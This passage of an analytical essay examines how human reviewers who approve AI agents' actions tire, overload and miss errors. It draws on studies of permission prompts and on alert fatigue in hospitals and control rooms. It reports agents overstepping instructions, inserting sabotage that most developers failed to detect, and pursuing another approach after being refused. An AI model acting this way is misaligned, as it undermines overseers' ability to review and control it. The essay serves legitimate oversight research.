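Charapko (2024) illustrates the idea with a hypothetical system that can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 750. A spike pushes the load past 1,000, and retries increase it further. The system stays overloaded after the spike ends and recovers only after its operators cut the normal load to below about 500. The same system can therefore be healthy or overloaded at a normal load of 750 requests a second, depending on what happened earlier.

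Brooker (2021), reviewing the work of Bronson and colleagues, objects that they overstate its novelty, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research already know such problems well. If so, the pattern isn't peculiar to computers, and human review has plausible equivalents of the retry. An agent will fix and resubmit a change that a reviewer rejects. People will appeal when a reviewer wrongly refuses their requests. Software may resubmit a request that nobody has answered within an hour.

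Charapko's numbers can be applied to human review. A reviewer can check 10 items an hour and receives 7.5 new ones. Normally one reviewed item in five comes back, so the reviewer does about 9.4 reviews an hour and keeps up. During a surge, the reviewer hurries, gives vaguer reasons and rejects sound work, so half of the reviewed items come back. When the surge ends, 7.5 new items and 5 returned ones arrive every hour, and the backlog keeps growing by 2.5 an hour even though the agents are producing no more than they did before the surge.

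If a is the share of items that return, a backlog shrinks only while new work stays below μ(1 − a), which here is 5 items an hour. If the organisation stops all new work, the backlog falls by 5 items an hour. Once the backlog is gone and the reviewer is working carefully again, they can handle 7.5 new items an hour, as before.

The loop depends on a rising return rate. If the rate had stayed at one in five, 9.5 items would arrive each hour after the surge, and the backlog would shrink by only one item every two hours. A manager watching that queue for a few days could easily conclude that it was stuck. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing models with simulations to predict when a computing service is vulnerable. A review team could roughly estimate its own vulnerability by recording what share of items return in quiet weeks and in busy ones.

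How reviewers respond to pressure probably determines whether the loop starts. Hasty rejections and unanswered requests lead to repeat submissions. Rubber-stamping causes hardly any at first, because approved work leaves the queue, although faulty approvals may create repair work weeks later. Fading attention could therefore protect a team from self-sustaining overload while letting more faults through.

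### How many machines one person can supervise

Robotics researchers faced the problem of one person and many machines well before language-model agents existed. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define fan-out, an estimate of how many robots one person can operate effectively at once:

FO = (NT + IE) / IE

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction effort (IE) is roughly the time a person needs to get it going again. An agent that works alone for 18 minutes and then needs two minutes of attention has a fan-out of 10.

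For ten such agents to get help without waiting, the person would have to be busy every minute and the agents would have to take turns perfectly. If they ask for help at random moments instead, then by a standard queueing calculation the person is busy about 83% of the time and each agent waits about four minutes for two minutes of attention.

Olsen and Goodrich also warn that interaction effort rises with the number of robots. The person has to choose which robot to help, work out what it has been doing (context acquisition), plan the next step and express it as an instruction. They think context acquisition is probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. If catching up doubles the attention each agent needs from two minutes to four, fan-out falls from 10 to 5.5. Greater autonomy doesn't necessarily help, because an agent that works alone all morning may leave far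 more for a person to understand.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add waiting time, WT, to the formula:

FO = NT / (IE + WT) + 1

With the four-minute wait, the example's fan-out drops from 10 to 4. To measure real waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones through two half-hour missions. Drones that needed help waited an average of 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed the problem. Unnoticed problems made up 63% of all waiting time in the easier missions and 72% in the harder ones. Including the waits reduced the predicted number of drones per operator by between 36% and 67%.

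In the most automated version, the software armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds, much as some approval systems for agents let an action proceed if nobody objects. Predicted capacity still fell by 36%. Another version predicted busy periods and recommended schedule changes, and its users became so absorbed in rearranging the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the comparison between versions is weak evidence. Even so, operators lost much more time by not noticing waiting items than through queueing, which matters because a plain queueing model assumes that the reviewer knows about every waiting item.

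Performance also seems to suffer before an operator reaches full capacity. Cummings and Mitchell cite several earlier studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010) found that busier operators left vehicles waiting longer, and that including this effect made the simulation more accurate.

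A reviewer who can check 10 items an hour reaches 70% load at seven items an hour. The M/M/1 formula gives an average time of only 20 minutes per item at that load, so the queue would look normal. If each agent needs two minutes of attention in every 20, one person could supervise at most seven agents without exceeding 70%. Coventry University reports a similar figure for automated vehicles, finding that one remote supervisor could handle five without being overwhelmed. Drones and cars are not coding agents, and the limit depends on how often each machine needs help, but these studies suggest that an organisation that plans for its reviewers to be fully occupied has planned for too few.

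### Telling the dynamics apart

The table shows the sign of each dynamic when it occurs alone, but real records may show several at once. Tired reviewers who approve too readily keep the queue short, but the faults they miss can still add to windup once found. A backlog that outlasts a surge could be an ordinary queue or a self-sustaining one. An organisation can tell them apart by counting new and returning items separately, though many ticketing systems don't do this by default.

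| Dynamic | During the overload | After new work returns to normal | Most useful measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrator windup | Pressure for stricter review builds up while reviewers are at their limit | Reviewers block too many sound actions, and do so for longer after a longer overload | Share of known sound actions that reviewers block |
| Plain queue | Backlog and waiting times grow, but accuracy holds | The backlog shrinks at the rate of spare capacity, and strictness does not change | Backlog, alongside a steady error rate |
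| Fading attention | Reviewers miss more faults, and the queue may stay short | Accuracy recovers once reviewers have rested | Share of planted errors that reviewers catch early and late in a session |
| Self-sustaining overload | Rework, repeat requests and appeals rise along with the backlog | The backlog persists or grows until someone cuts new work well below its normal level | Share of reviewed items that come back |

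## Experiments on people who approve agents' actions

Turan's simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action at first and one in five once exhausted. The real people Anthropic tested did worse than the exhausted simulated reviewer, even at the start of a session. Anthropic reported the experiment in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement about its coding agent. In auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into acceptable and dangerous) makes most of the approval decisions that users used to make.

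### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew it was an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, but the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

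The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89.0%, including 800 that testers had approved and all but six of those they had blocked. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the share blocked by only 0.6 percentage points over the classifier alone, to 89.6%.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers' relative decline of about 70% is not far from the 80% that Turan assumed.

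The decline probably reflects both fatigue and differences between the testers who reached the later prompts and those who didn't. Anthropic does not say that it assigned session lengths at random. Only people who had answered 50 prompts could meet the dangerous command after the 50th, and they may have been the people who click fastest. Such differences could produce a decline on their own. Suppose half the testers always block 29% of dangerous commands and the other half always block 5%. The average early in the session is 17%, but if only the second half reach 50 prompts, the average after that is 5%, even though nobody's attention has changed. Planting several dangerous commands per person would help separate the two effects, but a tester who spotted the first would be looking out for the rest.

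Fatigue within the session also can't explain why testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early on. They may already have had a habit of clicking through prompts, or may not have understood the commands. They also had no code of their own at stake. Someone who assumes a test environment contains nothing worth protecting might reasonably approve almost anything there, but would look harder at a command aimed at their employer's database.

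Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was justifying a change to its own product, though using an outside vendor to run the sessions reduces this concern somewhat. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but notes that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the commands. Auto mode's record on subtler cases is weaker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully. The 13.6% figure suggests that such people are rare, at least among paid testers.

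### What Claude Code users approve and bypass

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. This rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully they read the prompts. If one command in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of all commands, and a reviewer who catches only 13.6% of the dangerous ones approves 99.9%.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work, so they are willing to refuse. The contrast fits the idea that people read plans and click through commands, but it doesn't establish it, because a plan describes a whole approach and a user may reject one simply because they wanted something else. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. The paper concludes that repeated approval may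 reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

Many users have arranged to see fewer prompts, usually without choosing which risks to keep checking. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. In Anthropic's breakdown, 5% allow any command, and another 43% allow programs such as Python, which can run almost anything. About 62% had at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts off.

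Experience seems to have a similar effect. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports earlier Anthropic data showing that new users automatically approve about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises as they gain experience. Some of the increase may be justified trust.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study from outside Anthropic, analyses 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script also approves whatever code the script contains. The sample includes only reports of problems, so it can't show how often people bypass prompts without harm.

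Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. A model graded how severe any harm in each session was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it was at least roughly as severe as deleting rows from a production database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

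These are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so the gap could come entirely from how many harmless sessions are flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, of which 24 are seriously harmful. If the monitoring flags all 24 in manual mode plus 357 harmless sessions, 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions are seriously harmful. If it flags all 24 in auto mode plus 976 harmless sessions, the figure is 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally safe.

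Users also chose their own mode, and people working on production systems, where mistakes do the most harm, may prefer manual approval. The data came only from accounts that had agreed to its use. Having a model grade both groups by one standard is fair in principle, but if that model misses the same kinds of harm as the classifier, it will overlook what auto mode let through. The figures are decent evidence that serious harm gets past manual approval in real work, but they don't reliably show how much auto mode reduces it.

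### Missing errors without being overloaded

People miss a great deal even when they have little to review. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and passed them despite a hidden defect in two. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

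Participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first round of three tasks and 18 of 35 in the second. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. An organisation therefore can't count on reviewers to notice and report that they have started missing defects.

In 65 of the 71 hidden-defect tasks, participants did more than run the required checks, but in 23 tasks the extra work was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example. In 35 tasks they produced evidence that exposed the defect, though they misread it in five of those. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. The rates depend heavily on the defects chosen, since participants fixed 75% of them in one task and 8% in another. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes, a problem Anthropic's study also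 had.

*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that an agent had inserted. Even when a monitor displayed explicit warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code.

Reviewers can also miss a violation because the approval prompt leaves out the information they need to spot it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains raw rows.

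Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval prompt. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests.

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
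| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People with the ordinary prompt approved more than half of the unsafe requests, even though making twelve decisions in about 20 minutes is unlikely to have exhausted them. Most of the improvement came from adding information. Arranging that information around consequences may have helped further, but with 20 people per group, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

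The consequence prompts worked better but took about twice as long to answer, which matters when reviewers are at capacity. At the median times, one person can answer about 220 short prompts an hour, or about 108 consequence prompts. Suppose 220 requests arrive in an hour, half of them unsafe as in the experiment. With short prompts, about 60 unsafe requests get through. With consequence prompts, the reviewer wrongly approves about 13 unsafe requests and leaves another 56 unread. If unread requests run automatically, about 69 unsafe requests get through, more than with short prompts. If unread requests wait or expire, only the 13 that the reviewer wrongly approved get through.

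Reviewers can also get faster without becoming more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested a new display of a web-browsing agent's work on 12 people. With it, participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. In an earlier study by the same team, 12 people ran three tasks at once. The final result was wrong in one of nine usable attempts at ordering a pizza and in ten of twelve at working out the savings from aquarium passes. Nobody did the tasks one at a time for comparison, so it is unclear whether running them together caused the errors.

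### Changing the number of prompts

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, comes closest to varying reviewers' workload. 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling, went beyond the assigned task. One group had to decide whether to approve each of the 18 actions. A second group saw only the ten that a model had escalated, which included all seven that went beyond the task.

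The group with 18 prompts blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions, and the group with ten blocked 53.9%. Dividing total time by the number of prompts gives about eight seconds per decision in the first group and 12 in the second. Participants with fewer prompts spent longer on each on average but didn't block a larger share of the actions. Their average may be higher simply because the eight prompts the model handled were the quick ones. Participants were assigned to the two groups at random, which makes this comparison fairer than Anthropic's comparison of early and late prompts. But 18 prompts is well short of 50, so the result doesn't contradict a decline that starts later.

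A third group wrote rules in advance and then saw about 11 prompts on average. It blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions. Its members chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an overreaching action, they approved 133 of 199 requests. Yan added extra participants to this group without random assignment, so the comparison is weaker. Not every approval was a mistake. In the group that approved everything by hand, 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, and only seven allowed the public post.

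In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 participants supervised agents on multi-step tasks, confirming the work either at chosen points along the way or only at the end. Intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them, since catching an error early leaves less to redo. More frequent checks can therefore reduce a reviewer's total work. These results don't show whether reviewers would stay attentive through a full day of such checks.

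Long and colleagues let the number of agents vary. Sixteen developers worked with and without a tool that helped them plan tasks and see which agents needed attention. With the tool, they completed tickets (small units of coding work) at a 63% higher rate and supervised about one more agent at their busiest. They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents. They evidently used some of the capacity the tool freed to run more agents. In earlier interviews, a developer who ran five or six at a time described "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

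### After the load falls

None of these experiments overloaded people and then observed them after the load fell. Anthropic's experiment may have recorded fading attention, but it did not test whether attention recovered after a break. The others involved too few decisions to show much fatigue.

These experiments could hardly have produced a growing backlog, because agents sit idle while they wait for permission. Those by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues also could not produce self-sustaining overload, because the next scripted action appeared whatever the participant answered. Real agents can respond to a refusal by trying something else. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued with another approach.

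Integrator windup requires a stored record of errors. Anthropic's testers had no such record, because the dangerous command never ran and nothing alerted them to their mistake. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues did see failures, but the effect seems to have worn off quickly, as it would in an extremely leaky integrator. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, and one of 11 when one correct task came in between.

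But the second group had only six people, and participants did about equally well overall on hidden defects before and after a visible failure. Some also said that seeing their first-round results made them more careful in the second round. The success rate nearly doubled in that round, though practice could also explain the improvement. The comparison counts only missed defects, so it can't show whether anyone overcorrected by rejecting sound code.

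A direct test would raise the rate of requests from, say, ten an hour to 60 and then back to ten, with known dangerous and harmless actions planted in all three phases. Some participants would learn of their misses immediately and others only when the rush ended, and the length of the rush would vary at random. Participants affected by windup would block harmless actions in the last phase, especially after a long rush, while fatigued participants would miss dangerous actions during the rush. With one planted dangerous action per person, about 100 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 17% and 5%, and Anthropic's 1,053 testers could have filled ten groups of that size.

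## Alert fatigue and overload in hospitals, security teams and control rooms

Hospitals had overloaded reviewers long before there were AI agents to supervise. Nurses answer bedside monitors, doctors accept or dismiss warnings about the drugs they prescribe, and radiologists may read a hundred scans in one sitting. Researchers have measured all three groups at work, in some cases for years, whereas the experiments on people reviewing AI agents lasted minutes or hours.

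People use the term alert fatigue for at least four problems: there are too many alerts, the same alert keeps returning, most alerts are false, or the thing worth finding is so rare that people stop expecting it. These problems often occur together but need different remedies. For example, removing half of all alerts at random helps when there are too many, but not when 99% are false, because 99% of the remaining alerts will still be false.

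### Number and repetition

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tried to separate these causes using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Over three and a half years, the clinics' software showed them nearly 1.3 million reminders, such as a notice that a patient was due for a vaccination, and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings, so that rate had little room to fall.

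Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The total number of patients and visits a clinician handled made no detectable difference.

A 30% drop in the acceptance rate is enough to cancel the benefit of an extra reminder. Suppose a clinician gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.60 per visit. With four reminders, the rate falls to 14%, or 0.56 per visit, and with five it falls to 9.8%, or 0.49. If the relationship is causal, each reminder beyond about three per visit reduces the number that clinicians act on, and the typical clinician in the study was already getting 3.2.

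The link between more reminders and lower acceptance may not be causal. Ancker and colleagues compared averages across clinicians rather than the same clinician's busy and quiet days, and clinicians who get more reminders may differ in other ways. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit were more likely to accept reminders, which is hard to reconcile with a simple theory that too many alerts make clinicians ignore them.

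Repeated overrides are also ambiguous evidence of fatigue. Clinicians overrode 88% of a reminder's repeats if they had overridden it the first time, compared with 52% if they had accepted it. A doctor who had a good reason to dismiss a reminder the first time probably still has that reason when it reappears.

Of six new reminders that Ancker and colleagues followed, only one showed the pattern expected if people simply got used to alerts, with acceptance starting high and then falling. That reminder was for flu vaccination in older patients, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. But Ancker and colleagues also cite a trial in which doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Six reminders are too few to show that such declines are unusual.

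The wider literature doesn't settle how much the number of alerts matters. Ancker and colleagues describe an influential review that found clinicians override between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, but found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026), a more recent review, cites evidence that British nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more alerts and reported less vigilance than nurses who received fewer than ten. That evidence comes partly from the nurses' own reports, and it can't show whether the higher number of alerts came before the overrides and reduced vigilance.

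Removing alerts seems to help, but the usual measure, the override rate, overstates the benefit. At one children's hospital, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant drug alerts, so acceptance doubled from 7% to 14%. Removing alerts that pharmacists always override would raise the acceptance rate even if their attention didn't change. If they accept seven alerts in 100 and the hospital removes 50 that they always override, they now accept seven in 50, which is 14%.

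### False alarms

*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide et al., 2015) draws on 210 hours of video of 36 nurses caring for 40 children. A physician checked each alarm and found that 12.9% of those in intensive care and 1.0% of those on the general ward had called for any action.

Researchers timed nurses' responses to potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. They grouped the response times by how many alarms needing no action the same patient's equipment had produced in the previous two hours.

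| Alarms needing no action, previous two hours | Intensive care, median response | Intensive care, time by which nurses had answered 75% | Ward, median response | Ward, time by which nurses had answered 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In intensive care, response times rose throughout. On the ward, the median response time barely changed and was lowest in the noisiest group, but a quarter of the alarms in that group went unanswered for nearly an hour. A manager who tracked only the median would have missed those delays. But the noisiest groups were small, with 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward, and the alarms may have come from very few patients. Bonafide and colleagues also couldn't adjust for how busy each nurse was.

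A slow response isn't necessarily a mistake, either. A nurse who knows that a child keeps kicking off a sensor has good reason to finish another task first. In a later study at the same hospital, nurses took less than a minute on average to respond to alarms that needed action, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. McKnight's, a trade publication, reports that the typical response time for all alarms in that study rose from 6.1 minutes in the second hour of a shift to 14.1 in the eighth. Nurses responded much faster to the alarms that needed action, so they were evidently not ignoring alarms at random.

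Better sensors would solve only part of the problem. In intensive care, 75.6% of the alarms described the patient's condition correctly, about six times the share that needed action. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed and interviewed analysts in security operations centres, where staff watch an organisation's networks for attacks. The analysts similarly said that many of the alarms they dismissed were accurate reports of legitimate behaviour, such as an administrator running an unusual but authorised script. These are analysts' impressions and don't show how many real attacks the analysts missed.

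The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) covers 48 studies that looked at alerts, and 30 of them found mainly negative effects. In some of the hospitals studied, staff deliberately disabled or avoided alarms because earlier experience had worn them out. Claude Code users do much the same when they switch off permission prompts.

How tired people feel is a poor guide to whether alerts work. One participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said the record system's alerts caused no fatigue because staff didn't rely on them.

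A monitor that watches agents' actions can easily become as unreliable as the one on the children's ward. Suppose it flags 90% of dangerous actions and 1% of harmless ones. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then 100,000 actions produce 90 true alerts and 999 false ones, so 8% of the alerts are true. If the agents improve and only one action in 10,000 is dangerous, less than 1% of the alerts are true, even though the monitor is as accurate as before.

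### Rare targets

People who search for something themselves can miss it simply because it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images, a task meant to resemble baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

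*Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) summarises a later model from Wolfe's group that explains this through two decisions. People who rarely find anything stop each search sooner and require stronger evidence before reporting a target, so they miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms. In one experiment by Wolfe's group, misses increased during the session when targets were rare but not when they were common. Short bursts in which targets were common removed the effect.

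Fleck and Mitroff (2007) thought many of the misses were slips of the hand. When they let people correct their last answer, most of the effect disappeared. Wolfe's group found that the effect persisted in harder searches even when people could correct themselves. Results from radiology are also mixed. One chest x-ray study found no effect when the share of abnormal cases varied from 2% to 28%, but dangerous commands are probably far rarer than 2% in ordinary coding work.

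Each side of this dispute points to a different problem with approval prompts. Someone who has approved 200 harmless commands in a row may click yes on the next one before understanding it, and may also have stopped expecting danger. If the agent waited a few seconds before acting, an undo button would help with the first problem but not the second.

### Long sessions

The idea that attention fades during a long watch goes back to the Second World War, when radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement and have reproduced it many times in laboratories. But Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, counted 608 studies of the subject and only four set in real workplaces. Of those four, the original radar report found a decline, and a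 study of Norwegian breast screening found a small one. A later study of 16 radar operators found no decline, and airport screeners who worked for up to an hour, with breaks when they wanted them, detected as many simulated threats as those who worked for 20 minutes.

The only human data behind FALCON, the system that decides when to pass a case to a tiring expert, also came from breast screening. Zhang and colleagues checked FALCON against data from Cowley and Gale's *Time-of-day effects on mammographic film reading performance* (1997), in which the rate at which radiologists correctly recalled patients for further tests fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. Cowley and Gale found that performance declined after 70 or 80 minutes.

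Cowley and Gale's data came from a British self-assessment scheme in which radiologists read a test set of mammograms rather than those of patients awaiting a result. About a third of the 120 cases were cancers, compared with about one in 100 in ordinary screening. In their 2014 review, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe the result as a trend towards more missed cancers and fewer false alarms, but the statistical analysis showed only that performance was not the same throughout.

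The 2014 review also reanalysed six other test-set studies, with very different results. As readers worked through 100 chest CT scans, the share of abnormal scans they identified fell by 41 percentage points. The share fell by eight points across 100 chest x-rays and rose by 15 points across 27 mammograms. The CT readers had the least control over their pace, because the images scrolled at a fixed speed.

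In a 2024 study of real breast screening, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed the mammograms of 1,069,566 women in England, read by 360 experts. They found no change in the share of cancers detected as experts read up to 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more. The average time the experts spent per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, mostly because they recalled fewer women without cancer.

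Two experts read each woman's mammograms, often in opposite orders, so the researchers could check that the early cases weren't just different from the late ones. The odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five extra cases, with a confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008, which doesn't rule out a modest decline. At the lower end of that interval, the odds would fall by about a fifth over 200 cases.

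In the Norwegian study of 610,104 women, detected cancers fell by 5% and false alarms by 19% over the first 100 cases of a session, which fits the idea that experts become more reluctant to recall women as a session goes on. If reluctance is the main cause, the harm depends on how many borderline cases are cancers. English experts recall generously to begin with, so they may miss almost no additional cancers by recalling fewer women, but a reviewer who already approves nearly everything could miss many more real problems by becoming more reluctant to flag them.

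Fatigue curves like the one in FALCON are therefore plausible for some tasks and wrong for others. A system that applied the 12-point decline to English screening would take cases away from experts who were still reading them well.

### A tipping point on hospital wards

The studies so far mostly describe gradual change, but Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes (2013), in *Stress on the Ward*, looked for a threshold. They used the records of 82,280 patients with serious conditions, such as heart attacks and strokes, in 83 German hospitals. For each day of a patient's first week, they took the highest occupancy the patient had experienced in the department up to then. They fitted two straight lines relating occupancy to the risk of death and estimated from the data where the lines meet.

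Mortality risk rose steeply once occupancy passed an estimated 92.5% (confidence interval 88.9% to 96.0%). Below that point, fuller departments had no detectably higher mortality. Of the 541 deaths among patients exposed to occupancy above the threshold, Kuntz and colleagues attribute 78, or about one in seven, to high occupancy.

They attribute the threshold to buffers, which hide the strain until they are used up. As a department fills, managers postpone planned operations, bring in temporary staff and ask people to work longer. Once these options run out, nurses and doctors cut corners and make more mistakes under stress. A review team has similar buffers, such as overtime and postponing other work, so its error rate may look steady for weeks as the load rises and then increase quickly.

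The 92.5% figure doesn't transfer to other settings. Kuntz and colleagues didn't know how many beds each department could staff, so they defined full capacity as the department's busiest night. A department whose busiest night had 40 patients would reach the threshold at 37. Niggli's *Excessive bed occupancy in hospitals leads to rising mortality* reports a later Swiss study, which found that smaller hospitals reach their limit at much lower occupancy. When Kuntz and colleagues followed patients for two weeks instead of one, mortality also rose slightly with occupancy below the threshold, which suggests that the risk climbs slowly up to the threshold and much faster beyond it.

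Hospitals also discharge healthier patients early when beds are short, so those who remain are sicker and more likely to die even if their care is just as good. Two corrections for this gave almost the same threshold. That makes the result fairly strong for an observational study, though it reflects all of a hospital's care, not just how staff respond to alerts.

If there is a threshold, spreading the load matters as much as reducing it, because moving patients from a department above the threshold to one well below it prevents deaths without causing others. Kuntz and colleagues estimate that sharing capacity between nearby hospitals would have prevented 34% of the deaths due to high occupancy. Two review teams could also benefit from sharing their queues, provided each understood the other's work.

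### Alarm floods

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm upset the oil refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and about five hours later an explosion injured 26 people. According to the official investigation by the Health and Safety Executive (1997), two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one about every 2.4 seconds. Nobody could have worked through that many, but fewer alarms might not have prevented the explosion, because the investigators also blamed a valve that the control system wrongly showed as open, screens that gave no overview of the plant, and the decision to keep it running.

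Under EEMUA 191, the British industry guide to alarm systems, a long-run average of less than one alarm every ten minutes in ordinary operation is very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute is very likely to be unacceptable. In the ten minutes after a major upset, the guide considers that an operator should be able to manage up to ten alarms, while more than 100 is excessive and likely to make operators abandon the alarm system. The rate at Milford Haven was about 250 alarms per ten minutes. The American standard, ISA-18.2, treats ten alarms in ten minutes as the start of an alarm flood.

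These limits are expert guidance rather than measured breaking points, but a separate limit for emergencies is sensible. Spread over a month, 275 alarms add only 0.06 to the average number of alarms per ten minutes, so a plant could have an alarm flood like Milford Haven's every month and still meet the long-run target.

Alarms arrive together because one fault sets off many of them. Agents' requests could also arrive together, since a bad model update or a broken shared tool would affect every agent that used it. Twenty agents would then escalate at once, and the reviewer would see twenty seemingly separate problems with a single cause. Capacity planning that treats requests as independent, as the simplest queueing model does, would not account for these surges.

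### Rest, recovery and overreaction

Most of these studies weren't designed to observe what happens after the load falls. Kuntz and colleagues couldn't observe it because they recorded the highest occupancy a patient had experienced, a number that never goes down. The nurses responded more slowly as the shift went on, but the published summaries don't cover the next shift.

Breast screening provides the best evidence of a reset. The English experts began by recalling about 5% of women after at least eight hours away from reading, and about 4.7% after shorter breaks of 20 minutes or more. *The time course of cancer detection performance*, an earlier pilot study of seven readers by Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, also found that recall rates were 2.3 percentage points higher in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten.

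These experts were stricter and raised more false alarms after a break, which could look like overcorrection on a graph. But integrator windup requires an accumulation of known errors, and the experts learned of none during their break. Their strictness also depended on how long they had rested, not on how long they had been overloaded. A test for windup that gives reviewers a rush followed by a calm period would therefore need a comparison group that takes the same breaks without the rush, to distinguish windup from the ordinary effect of a break.

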